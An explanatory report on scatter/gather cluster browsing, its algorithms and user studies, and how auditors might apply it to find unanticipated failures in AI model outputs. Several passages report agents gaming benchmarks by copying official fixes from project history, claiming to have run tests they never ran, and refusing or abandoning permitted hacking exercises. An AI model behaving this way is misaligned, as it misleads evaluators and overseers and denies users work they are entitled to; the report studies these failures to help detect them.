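# Scatter/Gather Browsing for Finding Failures in AI Model Outputs

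## What is scatter/gather, and why would an auditor use it?

Scatter/gather is a way of browsing a large collection of texts without typing a search query. A computer sorts the collection into a few groups and briefly describes each one. A person picks the groups that look interesting, and the computer pools the texts in those groups and sorts them again into finer groups. The cycle repeats until few enough texts remain to read. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published the method in 1992 with news articles and similar documents in mind. AI models now produce large volumes of text, and an auditor could browse a model's responses in the same way to look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

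### The auditor's problem

In this report, an auditor is someone who examines a model's outputs to find where it goes wrong. An output is one response, or one transcript of a longer interaction, together with the prompt that produced it. A failure case is a single output that is wrong, harmful or otherwise unacceptable. A failure mode is a kind of failure that recurs across outputs and that someone can describe in words, such as "the model claims to have run a test that it never ran". A failure mode is unanticipated if no test, classifier or search for it existed before its discovery.

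An auditor's immediate obstacle is the volume of output. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, the British AI Security Institute describes running agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools) based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. The institute's usual headline figure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It doesn't show why an attempt failed, since an agent that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. In the transcripts, the institute's staff found that one agent had refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30 percent of their messages they said the task couldn't be solved with the information provided.

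People who work with models usually read only a few outputs. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. These researchers normally read the model's responses directly, often five to ten of them. One recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to bring out rare behaviour. The interviewees considered outliers disproportionately important for reliability and safety, but a random sample of ten outputs will miss a behaviour that occurs in one output in a hundred about nine times in ten.

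Searching transcripts for keywords is quicker than reading them, but it works only if the auditor picks the right words. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe 1,247 transcripts from hacking exercises on which a model had scored unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they saw agents decline key steps as "too dangerous". They then wrote a scanner that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in varied language and the wording differs between model generations. The team already knew it was looking for refusals, whereas an auditor who has not anticipated a failure mode does not know which words to search for.

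Using a second AI model to grade the outputs has a related problem. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, some agents looked up the official fix in the project's version history instead of working it out. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed such an action to a grader, Claude Opus 4.6, which rated it as a routine step of investigation. The grader recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the exploit. Zhong and colleagues accept that graders may improve, but argue that nobody can count on a grader to catch a category of misbehaviour it has not been primed to recognise.

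### Searching and browsing

The inventors of scatter/gather had met much the same difficulty with documents. David Karger, one of the four, explained it in the abstract of a Harvard talk, which Owens (1993) forwarded to an MIT mailing list in *interesting stuff at Hahvard*. Karger compared a keyword query to the index at the back of a book, which is useful to a reader who knows the contents and wants something specific, but useless to one who has never seen the book or has a broader question. The user of a keyword search must also know which words tell the documents apart. For example, "computer" is a good search term in an encyclopedia but a worthless one among the abstracts of a computing society. Karger's example of a broader question was a reader with a mass of New York Times articles who wants to know "what happened this year?"

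Scatter/gather supplies a table of contents instead. The software proposes topics and the user picks the relevant ones, which Karger considered a much easier task. The contents change with each choice, so *Scatter/Gather*, an undated slide by Cutting, Karger and colleagues, uses the phrase "dynamic table of contents". *Clustering in information retrieval*, a Stanford NLP textbook chapter, recommends this kind of navigation especially for users who are unsure which search terms to use, as an auditor looking for an unknown failure may well be. The chapter also cautions that it is hard to find good descriptive labels for clusters automatically.

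When scatter/gather appeared, specialists in document retrieval had a low opinion of clustering. It was slow, since its running time often grew with the square of the number of documents, and it did little to improve search results. Cutting, Karger and colleagues argued in *Scatter/Gather* (2017, a reprint of the 1992 paper) that these objections apply only when clustering is used to aid conventional search. They proposed clustering as a way to access documents in its own right, and addressed the speed problem with two fast algorithms, Buckshot and Fractionation.

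Karger saw browsing as a complement to search. A user could browse first to learn how to phrase a query, or search first and then browse the results when there were too many to read. An auditor could also combine the two, for example by searching for the typical wording of a failure mode that has already turned up once. In *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection*, Pirolli, Schank and colleagues (1996) tested browsing against keyword search for finding particular documents.

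### The news of August 1990

Cutting and colleagues illustrated the method with a session on about 5,000 articles that the New York Times News Service carried in August 1990. The user has no particular subject in mind and wants to know what happened that month.

The first scatter produced eight clusters, which the authors named Education, Domestic, Iraq, Arts, Sports, Oil, Germany and Legal for convenience. The user saw only a cluster digest for each, a short description made up of typical titles and frequent words. Iraq had invaded Kuwait on 2 August and the two German states were about to unite, so the big foreign stories were easy to recognise. The user gathered Iraq, Oil and Germany and left the other five.

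The computer pooled the articles from those three clusters and scattered them into eight new ones. Five now covered the Gulf crisis, divided into military deployment, politics, hostages, oil and the markets. The other three covered Germany, Pakistan and Africa, the last two of which were new. The user had seen enough of the major stories and gathered only Pakistan and Africa. The third scatter revealed events that the Iraq coverage had obscured, including the civil war in Liberia and the hostage-taking in Trinidad, where armed rebels had stormed the parliament.

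The small stories surfaced when they did because each scatter divides a smaller collection into the same number of clusters. Dividing 5,000 articles into eight clusters puts an average of 625 in each, so a story with fifty articles is unlikely to get its own cluster. If all clusters were the same size, gathering three of them would leave 1,875 articles, and gathering two of the next eight would leave about 470. The third scatter would then produce clusters of about 60. Real clusters vary a good deal in size, so these figures are rough.

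The user also had some luck. None of the cluster names in the first two rounds included Trinidad. The articles about it were in one of the two clusters the user happened to gather, and someone who had followed the military deployment instead would have missed them. The inventors ran this session as a demonstration on a collection they chose, without comparing scatter/gather to another method.

### How a computer judges that two texts are alike

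A cluster is a set of texts that the software groups together because they are more similar to one another than to the rest. The software usually measures similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts that a model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a small example with single words. They count how often each word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in a large body of text. "Cherry" gets the list [442, 8, 2], "digital" gets [5, 1683, 1670] and "information" gets [5, 3982, 3325]. The counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital", but the proportions are nearly the same, and proportions are what cosine similarity compares:

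cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words from scoring higher just because their counts are larger. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they have nothing in common. "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, while "information" and "cherry" score 0.018.

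The same calculation works for whole documents. The 1992 system used word counts, while current tools mostly use embeddings from neural networks. These lists are longer (3,072 numbers in the default set-up of Zhong and colleagues). Jurafsky and Martin note that the individual numbers in such learned embeddings have no clear interpretation, so an auditor can see that two outputs are close but can't tell why from the numbers.

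Browsing by cluster also depends on the cluster hypothesis, which assumes that documents relevant to the same need resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. In Stanford NLP's version, if one document in a cluster is relevant to a request, the others probably are too. This is a safe assumption for news, because articles about the same event, such as the Trinidad hostages, share names, places and a lot of vocabulary.

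### From articles to outputs

In an audit, outputs take the place of articles and failure modes take the place of stories. Suppose a travel company's AI assistant has produced 10,000 outputs and an auditor is looking for failures. The first scatter produces clusters about refunds, seat changes, hotels, baggage, visas and so on, each with a digest. The auditor reads a few outputs from each cluster, sets aside refunds and seat changes, which seem sound, and gathers visas and baggage. The thousands of correct answers about refunds correspond to the Iraq coverage. The second scatter separates the visa questions by region, and the auditor gathers the regions where an answer looked doubtful. The third scatter isolates a few dozen outputs about changing planes, many of which wrongly tell travellers that they don't need a transit visa. The auditor can now describe the failure mode and write a test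 for it.

Two measures from document retrieval help describe how well such a search went. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that were retrieved. If 40 of the 10,000 outputs contain the visa error, and the auditor's last cluster holds 60 outputs, 30 of them with the error, precision is 30/60, or 50 percent, and recall is 30/40, or 75 percent. Stanford NLP explains that accuracy is a poor guide because relevant items are usually so rare. In this example, an auditor who labeled all 10,000 outputs free of the error would be 99.6 percent accurate but would miss all 40 failures.

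Most people who search the web care about precision, while paralegals and intelligence analysts want high recall and accept some irrelevant material to get it. An auditor's needs are slightly different. A few clear cases may be enough to recognise a failure mode, and a purpose-built test can then find the rest, so missing ten of the 40 visa errors matters less than missing visa errors altogether. The auditor also can't calculate recall in a real audit, because nobody knows in advance that there are 40 errors to find.

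### A failure is not a topic

The travel example was easy because the failure coincided with a subject. All the bad outputs were about transit visas, so a program that groups texts by subject would tend to put them together. But many failures are spread across subjects. A model that invents sources may do so in answers on medicine, law and gardening, and the invented citations will be a small part of each text. Clustering by subject would then spread the failures thinly over many clusters, and further rounds would divide them again. Digests are also less useful for finding failures than for browsing news. The word "hostages" in a news digest points to an event, but "visa, passport, airport" in a digest of outputs doesn't show whether the advice was right.

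Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem with coding agents. Two agents that search for a function definition in two unrelated software projects are doing the same thing, but the raw text of their actions can cluster by project instead of by behaviour because it is full of project-specific names. To fix this, they have a language model summarise each action in general terms before computing the embeddings.

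Model failures may not group by subject as news stories do. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 test questions that at least one leading model had failed, taken from six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. When he grouped the questions by their text alone, 40 percent of the clusters contained questions from more than one benchmark. When he grouped them mainly by which of 18 models had failed them, 86.7 percent did, and general-knowledge questions were grouped with programming tasks. However, Saban counts 836 of the questions as universal failures, so some of the shared pattern may reflect only shared difficulty. He also clustered questions, whereas an auditor would cluster outputs.

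However, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown loophole when they used their tool, Hodoscope, to compare the actions of several models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed. One cluster of actions was unusually common for the model MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers read examples from it and found that the agent was recovering the original code from the project's history. The discovery took less than ten minutes of reading. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

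However, Hodoscope differs from scatter/gather because it finds what is distinctive by comparing one group of outputs with another, and it does not pool and re-cluster a selection. The people reading the clusters in this case had also built the tool. No published controlled trial appears to have given auditors scatter/gather and measured which unanticipated failure modes they found, so scatter/gather's value for auditing must be judged largely from studies of people browsing documents and from newer tools that share some of its steps.

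## How does the original algorithm work?

Each scatter in the August 1990 session had to finish while a user waited, but the usual clustering methods of the time were too slow because they compared every document with every other. Cutting and colleagues ran the slow clustering on small batches of documents instead of the whole collection. Each step is simple enough to follow by hand. Several choices that suit news articles also make it harder for an auditor to find rare failures.

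### Turning articles into profiles

The program counts how often each word occurs in an article and takes the square root of every count, so that a word one writer happens to repeat a lot doesn't dominate the comparison. Suppose one article contains "Iraq" 25 times and "oil" 4 times, while another contains "Iraq" 4 times and "oil" 9 times. Their cosine similarity is 0.55 with the raw counts and 0.82 with the square roots, which are (5, 2) and (2, 3).

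The program then scales each list to a length of 1 to get the article's profile. It makes a profile for a group of articles by adding up the members' profiles and scaling the sum to a length of 1. The group's profile points in the members' average direction, so it can serve as the group's centre.

A few odd articles can pull that centre away from the rest. To prevent this, the program can use a trimmed profile, which adds up only the members most similar to the group's full profile. The odd articles stay in the group but no longer affect its centre. That makes sense for news, where an article that fits badly may be in the wrong group. But if five out of 1,000 answers about baggage invent a fee, those five may well be the odd ones, and trimming removes what little influence they had.

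### Buckshot

Buckshot is the faster of the two algorithms. With n documents and k clusters, it works like this:

1. Draw a random seed sample of √(kn) documents.
2. Cluster the sample by group-average agglomeration until k groups remain.
3. Use the profiles of those k groups as centres.
4. Assign every document in the collection to the centre it resembles most.
5. Recompute the centres from the new clusters and repeat the assignment, twice.

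Group-average agglomeration starts with every sampled document in a group of its own. At each step it merges the two groups whose union would have the highest average similarity between members. There is a shortcut for calculating that average. If a group has g members, and L is the length of the sum of their profiles before scaling, the average similarity is

(L² − g) / (g(g − 1))

For three articles with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, L² is 3 + 2 × 1.8 = 6.6, and the formula gives 3.6/6 = 0.6, which is the average of the three similarities. The program therefore only has to store one summed list per group and doesn't need to revisit the individual pairs.

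Buckshot is fast because it runs agglomeration only on a small sample. Agglomeration takes time proportional to the square of the number of items, so running it on the whole collection would take time proportional to n². On a sample of √(kn) documents, it takes time proportional to (√(kn))², which is kn. Each round of assignment compares n documents with k centres, which takes kn comparisons. Since the number of rounds is fixed, the total time is also proportional to kn, so doubling the collection only doubles the time.

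The printed record of the August 1990 session fits the formula. For 4,970 articles and eight clusters, the formula gives √(8 × 4,970) ≈ 199.4, and the program drew a sample of 199. Since 199² is about 40,000 and 4,970² is almost 25 million, sampling reduced the work of agglomeration by a factor of roughly 600. The three scatters took 131, 54 and 11 seconds, and the later ones were quicker because the user had discarded part of the collection.

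The centres come from only 4 percent of the articles, so the sample may miss a small group entirely. An auditor today has less need to take that risk. An ordinary computer can compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 outputs, so the auditor can run the agglomeration on the whole collection. A million outputs make 500 billion pairs, and at that size a shortcut like Buckshot is useful again. The auditor could also use a later algorithm, LAIR2. In *Dynamicity vs. Effectiveness*, a study by Ke, Sugimoto and Mostafa, users judged its clusters to be significantly better than Buckshot's.

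### Fractionation, Split and Join

Fractionation finds its centres without sampling. The program divides the collection into buckets of a fixed size, m, and runs the agglomeration inside each bucket until the number of groups is a set fraction of the number of documents. It then treats each group as a document and repeats the process with new buckets until k groups remain. For example, with buckets of 200 and a fraction of one quarter, 5,000 articles would become 1,250 groups, then about 310, then about 80, and a last round would merge those into eight. Before the first round, the program sorts the collection so that neighbouring articles tend to share a fairly common word, which makes similar articles more likely to share a bucket early on.

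The first round handles n/m buckets, each in time proportional to m², so the round takes time proportional to nm. With a fraction of one quarter, each later round takes a quarter as long as the one before, and all the rounds together take only a third longer than the first. If m is a fixed multiple of k, Fractionation also runs in time proportional to kn. It is slower than Buckshot in practice, but it uses every document to find the centres. The inventors therefore suggested Fractionation for the first scatter, which the computer can prepare in advance, and Buckshot for the later ones, when the user is waiting.

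Two more operations, Split and Join, refine the clusters. Split divides a cluster in two by running Buckshot on it with k = 2. The program can apply Split to every cluster or only to those with low average similarity between members. Join merges clusters whose digests are too similar for a user to tell apart. It merges two clusters if their lists of most prominent words overlap by more than a set amount.

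Join is risky in an audit. If the travel assistant's outputs about transit visas formed two clusters, one of correct answers and one of wrong ones, both would have "visa", "transit", "passport" and "airport" among their most prominent words, so Join would merge them. Two clusters with the same vocabulary are a nuisance for a newspaper reader, but an auditor may want to know why the program separated them. It would be safer to leave Join off and accept some duplicate clusters.

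### What the user sees

The cluster digest comes from the same profiles. Its topical words are those with the highest weights in the cluster's profile, and its typical titles are those of the documents whose profiles are closest to the cluster's profile. In the interface that Pirolli and colleagues tested, users saw ten clusters at a time, each with topical words and three typical titles.

*Method of constant interaction-time clustering applied to document browsing*, a patent filed in 1993 by three of the inventors, Pedersen, Karger and Cutting, reproduces some digests from Tipster, a collection of more than 700,000 documents built for testing search systems. One cluster of 2,854 documents has the topical words "israeli, palestinian, israel, arab, bank, gaza", which make its subject easy to recognise. The titles are less reliable. In a cluster of 153,421 documents, one of the typical documents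 is titled only "URGENT", and another cluster lists a document under its file number.

The first scatter of Tipster produced five clusters that roughly matched the collection's five sources: government regulations, agency news, business news, computer magazines and energy research. That was helpful to someone who didn't know what Tipster contained. An auditor who pools outputs from several products or sets of prompts should likewise expect the first scatter to mostly recover divisions the auditor already knew about.

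The algorithm picks typical documents from the middle of each cluster. An auditor who reads only these sees the model's most ordinary behaviour on each subject and will probably miss a failure that affects one answer in fifty.

Very short documents can also form their own cluster. Hearst and Pedersen (1996), in *Reexamining the Cluster Hypothesis*, applied scatter/gather to search results and often found small "junk" clusters of texts too brief to classify. They considered this useful because it separated out articles unlikely to be relevant. In a collection of model outputs, the very short ones may include refusals, empty replies and answers that break off halfway, so an auditor should open the junk cluster first.

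### Different clusters from the same collection

Buckshot samples documents at random, so it can return different clusters each time it runs on the same collection. Cutting and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, repeated runs gave broadly similar clusters, and because a person who is browsing gains more from a quick outline than from a perfect one. Hearst and Pedersen explain that Fractionation always gives the same groups for the same documents in the same order, but changing the order can change the groups.

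"Broadly similar" was an impression, but newer work has measured the similarity between runs of other algorithms. The adjusted Rand index measures how much two clusterings agree on which pairs of texts belong together. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard tools for finding topics in text often score only about 0.72 between runs that differ only in their random starting point.

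The disagreement may be worst for the texts that matter most to an auditor, since an unanticipated failure mode is likely to fit no standard category. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system built from language models that sorted a set of user requests, 1,000 of which belonged to none of the standard categories. One run put 711 of these into ordinary clusters and another put only 109 there, the largest source of variation observed between runs. The system worked quite differently from Buckshot, so the result may not apply to it.

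Variation in the clusters matters more for an audit's negative findings than for its positive ones. If an auditor finds 30 outputs with wrong visa advice, anyone can read them and confirm the error, whatever clusters they came from. But if the auditor reports finding no serious failures, that conclusion depends on which clusters happened to appear and which ones the auditor gathered. The effect can build up over several rounds, because an output in a cluster discarded after the first scatter is missing from all the later ones.

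To let someone else retrace the session, the auditor has to save more than the outputs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, recorded a fingerprint of the data, the versions of the code and its components, the settings, the times and the raw results for their runs. A scatter/gather session also needs the order of the documents, the random seed, and a log of which clusters the auditor gathered in each round. With all of this, a second auditor can reproduce the clusters exactly.

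An exact repeat doesn't show whether the clusters were a fluke, so the auditor should also rerun the clustering with different random numbers. Miller and Alexander (2025) provide a template in *Moving Past Single Metrics*. They clustered 30,000 short Twitter biographies, then repeated the clustering with 100 different random starts and compared each result with the original. They also repeated it 100 times on a random 80 percent of the biographies, and another 100 times on a random 80 percent of the numbers in each embedding. They caution that clusters can be stable without being meaningful, so somebody still has to read them. The extra runs can also help the auditor spot failures, because a failure mode scattered over several clusters in one run may be grouped together in the next.

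Fixing the categories in advance can reduce the variation. Bagal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments ten times for each of three questions and asked it for the main themes. They measured "theme churn", defined as 1 − 2M/(A + B) for two answers with A and B themes, M of them shared. Two lists of five themes that share only one have a churn of 0.8. When the model grouped the comments afresh each time, the average churn was 0.765. When an agent using the same model worked from a stored set of themes, with each comment already assigned, churn fell to 0.104. Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured only consistency, and a system can repeat the same wrong answer. A stored set of themes is also a poor fit for an audit meant to find a category nobody has thought of yet.

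### Clustering in advance to save time

The inventors of scatter/gather began fixing part of the clustering in advance for a different reason, which was speed. Their program handled about 3,000 documents a minute, so a single scatter of Tipster would have taken around four hours. *Constant Interaction-time Scatter/gather Browsing Of Very Large Document Collections* (Cutting, Karger and Pedersen, 1993) presented a version in which the waiting time no longer depends on the size of the collection.

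The algorithm does most of its computation before the user starts browsing. It builds a tree by dividing the collection into a few clusters, then dividing each cluster again until it reaches single documents. Each branching point, which Pedersen and colleagues call a metadocument, stands for all the documents below it. If the divisions are reasonably even, building the tree takes time proportional to kn log n. For Tipster, this took 40 hours on a workstation of the time.

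When the user asks for a scatter, the program starts from the metadocuments the user has gathered, or from the top of the tree in the first round. It repeatedly replaces the metadocument that contains the most documents with its immediate branches until it has a set number of metadocuments, such as 200 or 500. It then clusters these as if each were a single document. The number of items to cluster is therefore about the same whether the collection holds ten thousand documents or ten million.

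This alone did not save much time. A metadocument's profile is the sum of the profiles below it, so near the top of the tree it contains almost every word in the collection, and comparing such long profiles took nearly as long as clustering the original documents. The inventors therefore cut every metadocument's profile to the same number of words, for example the 50 with the highest weights. With that change and a limit of 200 metadocuments, a scatter of Tipster took about 20 seconds.

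The scheme relies on an assumption called the Cluster Refinement Hypothesis. If two documents are similar enough to share one of 500 small clusters, they will probably also share one of ten large ones, so the program loses little by moving them together. This is plausible for subjects but less so for failures. An answer with an invented citation and a sound answer to the same medical question may be near neighbours in the tree, and the program will then keep them together until the user has narrowed the collection considerably. The shortened profiles make this worse, since the words typical of a rare failure will seldom be among a metadocument's 50 highest-weighted words.

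In the Tipster session, the first scatter covered 743,060 documents, so 200 metadocuments would hold an average of about 3,700 each, and that round could not separate documents within the same metadocument. By the third scatter, the average was below 400. By then the user had gathered only the clusters on police actions and foreign affairs, yet one of the ten new clusters contained 2,159 documents and had the topical words "patient, study, metal, structure". Two of its three typical documents were research abstracts from the Department of Energy. The abstracts were probably gathered because they were in metadocuments that consisted mostly of news, although an ordinary clustering error could have had the same effect.

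### What fixed clusters cannot do

A tree built in advance also can't adapt fully to what the user has selected. Hearst and Pedersen illustrate this with two searches for articles about cars. When the search included the word "electric", one of the clusters was about alternative-energy vehicles. When they replaced "electric" with "safety", two clusters on different aspects of car safety took that cluster's place, while the clusters on imports and exports remained. They conclude that a static clustering could not have produced this shift. In another example, they gathered encyclopedia articles on astronomy and scattered them again, and the program separated the biographies of astronomers from the rest, dividing the articles by type instead of by subject.

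That kind of change is one of the main reasons for an auditor to re-cluster. Once all the remaining outputs are about visas, the subject no longer distinguishes them, so differences in how the model answers are more likely to shape the clusters. The 1993 scheme keeps some of this flexibility because it regroups the metadocuments in every round. A completely static hierarchy, which Stanford NLP describes as an alternative to scatter/gather, has none because the user's choices don't affect it.

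The fixed tree also causes a problem when the auditor starts with a keyword search, because the results may be spread across many branches. *Method and apparatus for almost-constant-time clustering of arbitrary corpus subsets*, a later Xerox patent by Silverstein, adapts the scheme to such selections. The program breaks up the metadocuments that fit the selection worst, instead of always the largest ones, and drops any branches that contain nothing the user selected. In one version, fit is the share of a metadocument's documents that belong to the selection. A large metadocument with a fairly good share therefore stays whole even if it holds many unselected documents. The program then clusters it as one unit, which can make the clusters very uneven in size, so Silverstein suggests weighting the measure to break up large metadocuments sooner. After clustering, the program also removes the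 remaining unselected documents. Allowing more metadocuments makes the result more precise but slower, so the user can choose between precision and speed.

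## What did studies of users find?

The inventors of scatter/gather tried it on questions they chose themselves. From 1996, researchers gave other people tasks to do with it and usually compared it with an ordinary search tool. People who had to browse an entire collection found fewer relevant documents than people who searched, but they got a broader picture of what it contained. The method did much better when a search had already narrowed the collection. The participants in these studies were looking for documents on a subject, and none was an auditor looking for failures.

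### Browsing a whole collection

Pirolli and colleagues asked 16 adults, 12 of them Stanford graduate students, to find articles in 2.2 gigabytes of text from the Tipster collection. Eight used scatter/gather and could not type a query. The other eight used SimSearch, a program that returned the documents most similar to the words the user entered. Everyone worked on six topics for which experts had already identified the relevant documents. Easy topics had an average of 865 relevant documents, medium topics 303 and hard topics 46.

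The searchers saved 10.40 relevant documents per topic, against 5.44 for the scatter/gather users, and they were faster. Four of the scatter/gather users had a limit of one hour for three topics and still took about twice as long as the searchers. The other four had no limit and also had to estimate how much of each cluster was relevant, which made them take roughly twice as long as the first four. The scatter/gather users saved nothing on 13 of their 48 attempts, whereas every searcher saved at least one document for every topic.

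Pirolli and colleagues report an average of 12.26 documents saved, relevant or not, with scatter/gather and 16.44 with SimSearch. But their averages for easy, medium and hard topics imply a scatter/gather average of about 21. A single attempt in which someone saved roughly 450 documents would explain the discrepancy, and the paper mentions a large outlier. Either way, the difference between the two groups' totals was not statistically significant. The scatter/gather results varied so much that Pirolli and colleagues called the method "hit and miss".

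The size of the collection helps explain the misses. A hard topic with 46 relevant documents accounts for only about one in 15,000 documents in Tipster. Ten clusters of equal size would hold some 70,000 documents each. A user can't work out from a few topical words and three titles which cluster contains those 46, so they have to guess in every round. Pirolli and colleagues knew this was a hard test, because scatter/gather's inventors had never meant it to replace search.

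### What people learned by browsing

The same experiment also measured what participants learned about the collection. After each session, they wrote search terms for given topics and drew a tree diagram of the subjects they thought the collection covered.

The scatter/gather users came up with more search terms that did not appear in the topic descriptions. An auditor could use such terms, but the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. The reported t-value of 2.01 passes the usual 5 percent threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will favour scatter/gather.

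The diagrams differed more clearly. Scatter/gather users drew more main branches, and 52 percent of their topics were general ones such as "law", compared with 31 percent for the searchers. The searchers mostly wrote down subjects close to their assigned topics, along with labels such as "news" or the name of a newspaper. Scatter/gather users who had seen more screens of clusters drew broader diagrams, but not deeper ones. This fits the idea that browsing itself taught them the range of subjects.

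The scatter/gather users also agreed more with one another. Two of their diagrams shared an average of 10 percent of their topics, compared with 5 percent for two searchers' diagrams. This agreement doesn't show that the diagrams were accurate, because the scatter/gather users had all read digests produced by the same software and could have picked up the same words even if the clusters gave a poor picture of the collection. Pirolli and colleagues did not check the diagrams against an independent description of what Tipster contained.

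### Browsing the results of a search

Hearst and Pedersen used scatter/gather on a much smaller set of documents, the top results of a search. They ran 49 test queries on more than two gigabytes of Tipster text and sorted the top 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 results for each query into five clusters. They already knew which documents were relevant, so they could see which clusters those documents fell into.

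The best cluster, the one with the most relevant documents, almost always held at least half of all the relevant documents that the search had returned. For the top 250 results, Hearst and Pedersen compared its share with the share expected by chance, which is more than a fifth because the best cluster is picked from five. For the 29 queries with up to 20 relevant results, the best cluster held 80 percent of them on average, against 32 percent expected by chance. For the six queries with 21 to 40, the figures were 89 and 27 percent, and for the 14 queries with more than 40, they were 74 and 24 percent.

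This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the chance figures assume that every cluster is equally likely to receive a relevant document, while real clusters differ in size. In the paper's example of a search about electric cars, the five clusters held 8, 25, 48, 16 and 3 documents. If the relevant documents were spread at random, the largest cluster would hold about 48 percent of them. The observed shares are still well above that.

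Hearst and Pedersen then asked whether reading the best cluster works better than reading the same number of documents from the top of the search results. They used average precision, which is calculated by taking the precision at each relevant document in a list and averaging over all relevant documents in the collection, with a zero for each one missing from the list. If a collection has four relevant documents and a list contains two of them, in first and fourth place, the score is (1/1 + 2/4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375. The scores in this experiment are very low because the short lists left out most of the relevant documents.

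| Search results clustered | Top of the search results | Best cluster, sorted by closeness to the query | Best cluster, sorted by closeness to the cluster's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.031 (+53%) | 0.036 (+75%) |
| 250 | 0.027 | 0.044 (+64%) | 0.048 (+79%) |
| 500 | 0.033 | 0.045 (+36%) | 0.047 (+44%) |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.046 (+19%) | 0.038 (−1.5%) |

The gain shrank as the set of results grew, and at 1,000 results it disappeared when documents were sorted by closeness to the cluster's centre. Hearst and Pedersen attribute this to cluster size. Splitting 1,000 documents into five clusters puts 200 in each on average, and a cluster that large no longer has a sharply defined subject. A second round of clustering restored most of the gain. After two rounds on 1,000 results, the best cluster beat the top of the search results by 56 percent when sorted by closeness to the query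 and by 50 percent when sorted by closeness to the centre. Clusters of about 20 to 50 documents worked best.

### Picking the right cluster

The figures in the table are a best case, because the researchers used the known relevance of each document to find the best cluster, while a user has only the digests. Hearst and Pedersen therefore studied which clusters four Berkeley graduate students chose. Each student worked through 13 queries, with up to 30 minutes per query. In 31 of 38 cases, the clusters a student opened after the first search included the one with the most relevant documents.

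The students' choices included the best cluster in 31 of 38 cases, or 82 percent, but in 16 of the 38 the student chose two or three clusters, and these choices always included the best one. When the student chose only one cluster, it was the best one in 15 of 22 cases, or 68 percent. Random picks from four or five clusters would succeed 20 to 25 percent of the time, so the digests clearly helped. With only 22 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 84 percent, and the uncertainty is larger still because the cases come from only four people.

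The count also has limitations. It leaves out cases where no relevant documents were evident, and it ranks the clusters by their first 11 documents because the logs did not record the rest. The students were not told to pick the best cluster, so some may have opened another one out of curiosity. In interviews afterwards, they said they used the clusters mainly to narrow the results and discard unpromising ones. One student was especially enthusiastic about this but worried about discarding good documents along with the bad.

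### How well does the cluster hypothesis hold?

Scatter/gather can only work this well if relevant documents resemble one another, as the cluster hypothesis assumes. Researchers had been testing that assumption for years, with mixed results. The standard test compared how similar relevant documents were to each other with how similar they were to irrelevant ones. Voorhees (1985), in *The Cluster Hypothesis Revisited*, pointed out a weakness in this test. There are so many irrelevant documents that even if only a tiny share closely resemble a relevant document, that share can outnumber its relevant neighbours.

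Her alternative was to take each relevant document, find the five documents most similar to it, and count how many of those were relevant too. She did this for four collections of scientific documents:

| Collection | Documents | No relevant neighbours | At most one | Four or five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED (biomedicine) | 1,033 | 8% | 19% | 41% |
| CACM (computer science) | 3,204 | 28% | 57% | 8% |
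| CISI (documentation) | 1,460 | 38% | 68% | 4% |
| INSPEC (electrical engineering) | 12,684 | 46% | 70% | 9% |

Voorhees concluded that the hypothesis holds for MED, fails for CISI and holds to a limited extent for the other two collections. INSPEC had looked good on the older test, but nearly half of its relevant documents had no relevant neighbour.

Still, even the INSPEC result is far better than chance. A query had 33 relevant documents on average out of 12,684, so five documents drawn at random would include a relevant one only about 1 percent of the time. The five nearest neighbours of a relevant document included at least one other relevant document 54 percent of the time. If model failures clustered like this, an auditor who found one failure would benefit from reading its nearest neighbours, though most of them would probably be fine.

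Voorhees also compared searches that retrieve whole clusters with searches that pick individual documents from them. Picking individual documents almost always worked better. In MED, 60 percent of the first ten documents were relevant when the program picked individual documents, compared with 55 percent when it retrieved whole clusters and 58 percent in a plain search without clusters. The neighbour test did not predict where clustering would help. Picking from clusters did slightly better than plain search in CISI, where the hypothesis failed, and worse in INSPEC and CACM.

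Hearst and Pedersen give two reasons why they succeeded where earlier work had not. Their collection was far larger, with many full texts instead of titles and abstracts. More importantly, they clustered only the documents a query returned, while earlier researchers clustered the whole collection in advance. They therefore keep the cluster hypothesis but add that how documents group depends on which other documents are in the set.

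In a simulation across standard test collections, Leuski's *Evaluating Document Clustering for Interactive Information Retrieval* found that clustering search results led to the relevant documents significantly faster than a ranked list. The simulated user works through clusters of the top 50 results and can leave a cluster as soon as its first documents look irrelevant. For example, someone wants reviews of K2 skis, and the first review is sixth in the search results. With clustering, the user reaches it after three documents by skipping a cluster about the manufacturer and another of shops. The simulated user always recognises a relevant document, but an auditor may miss a subtle error.

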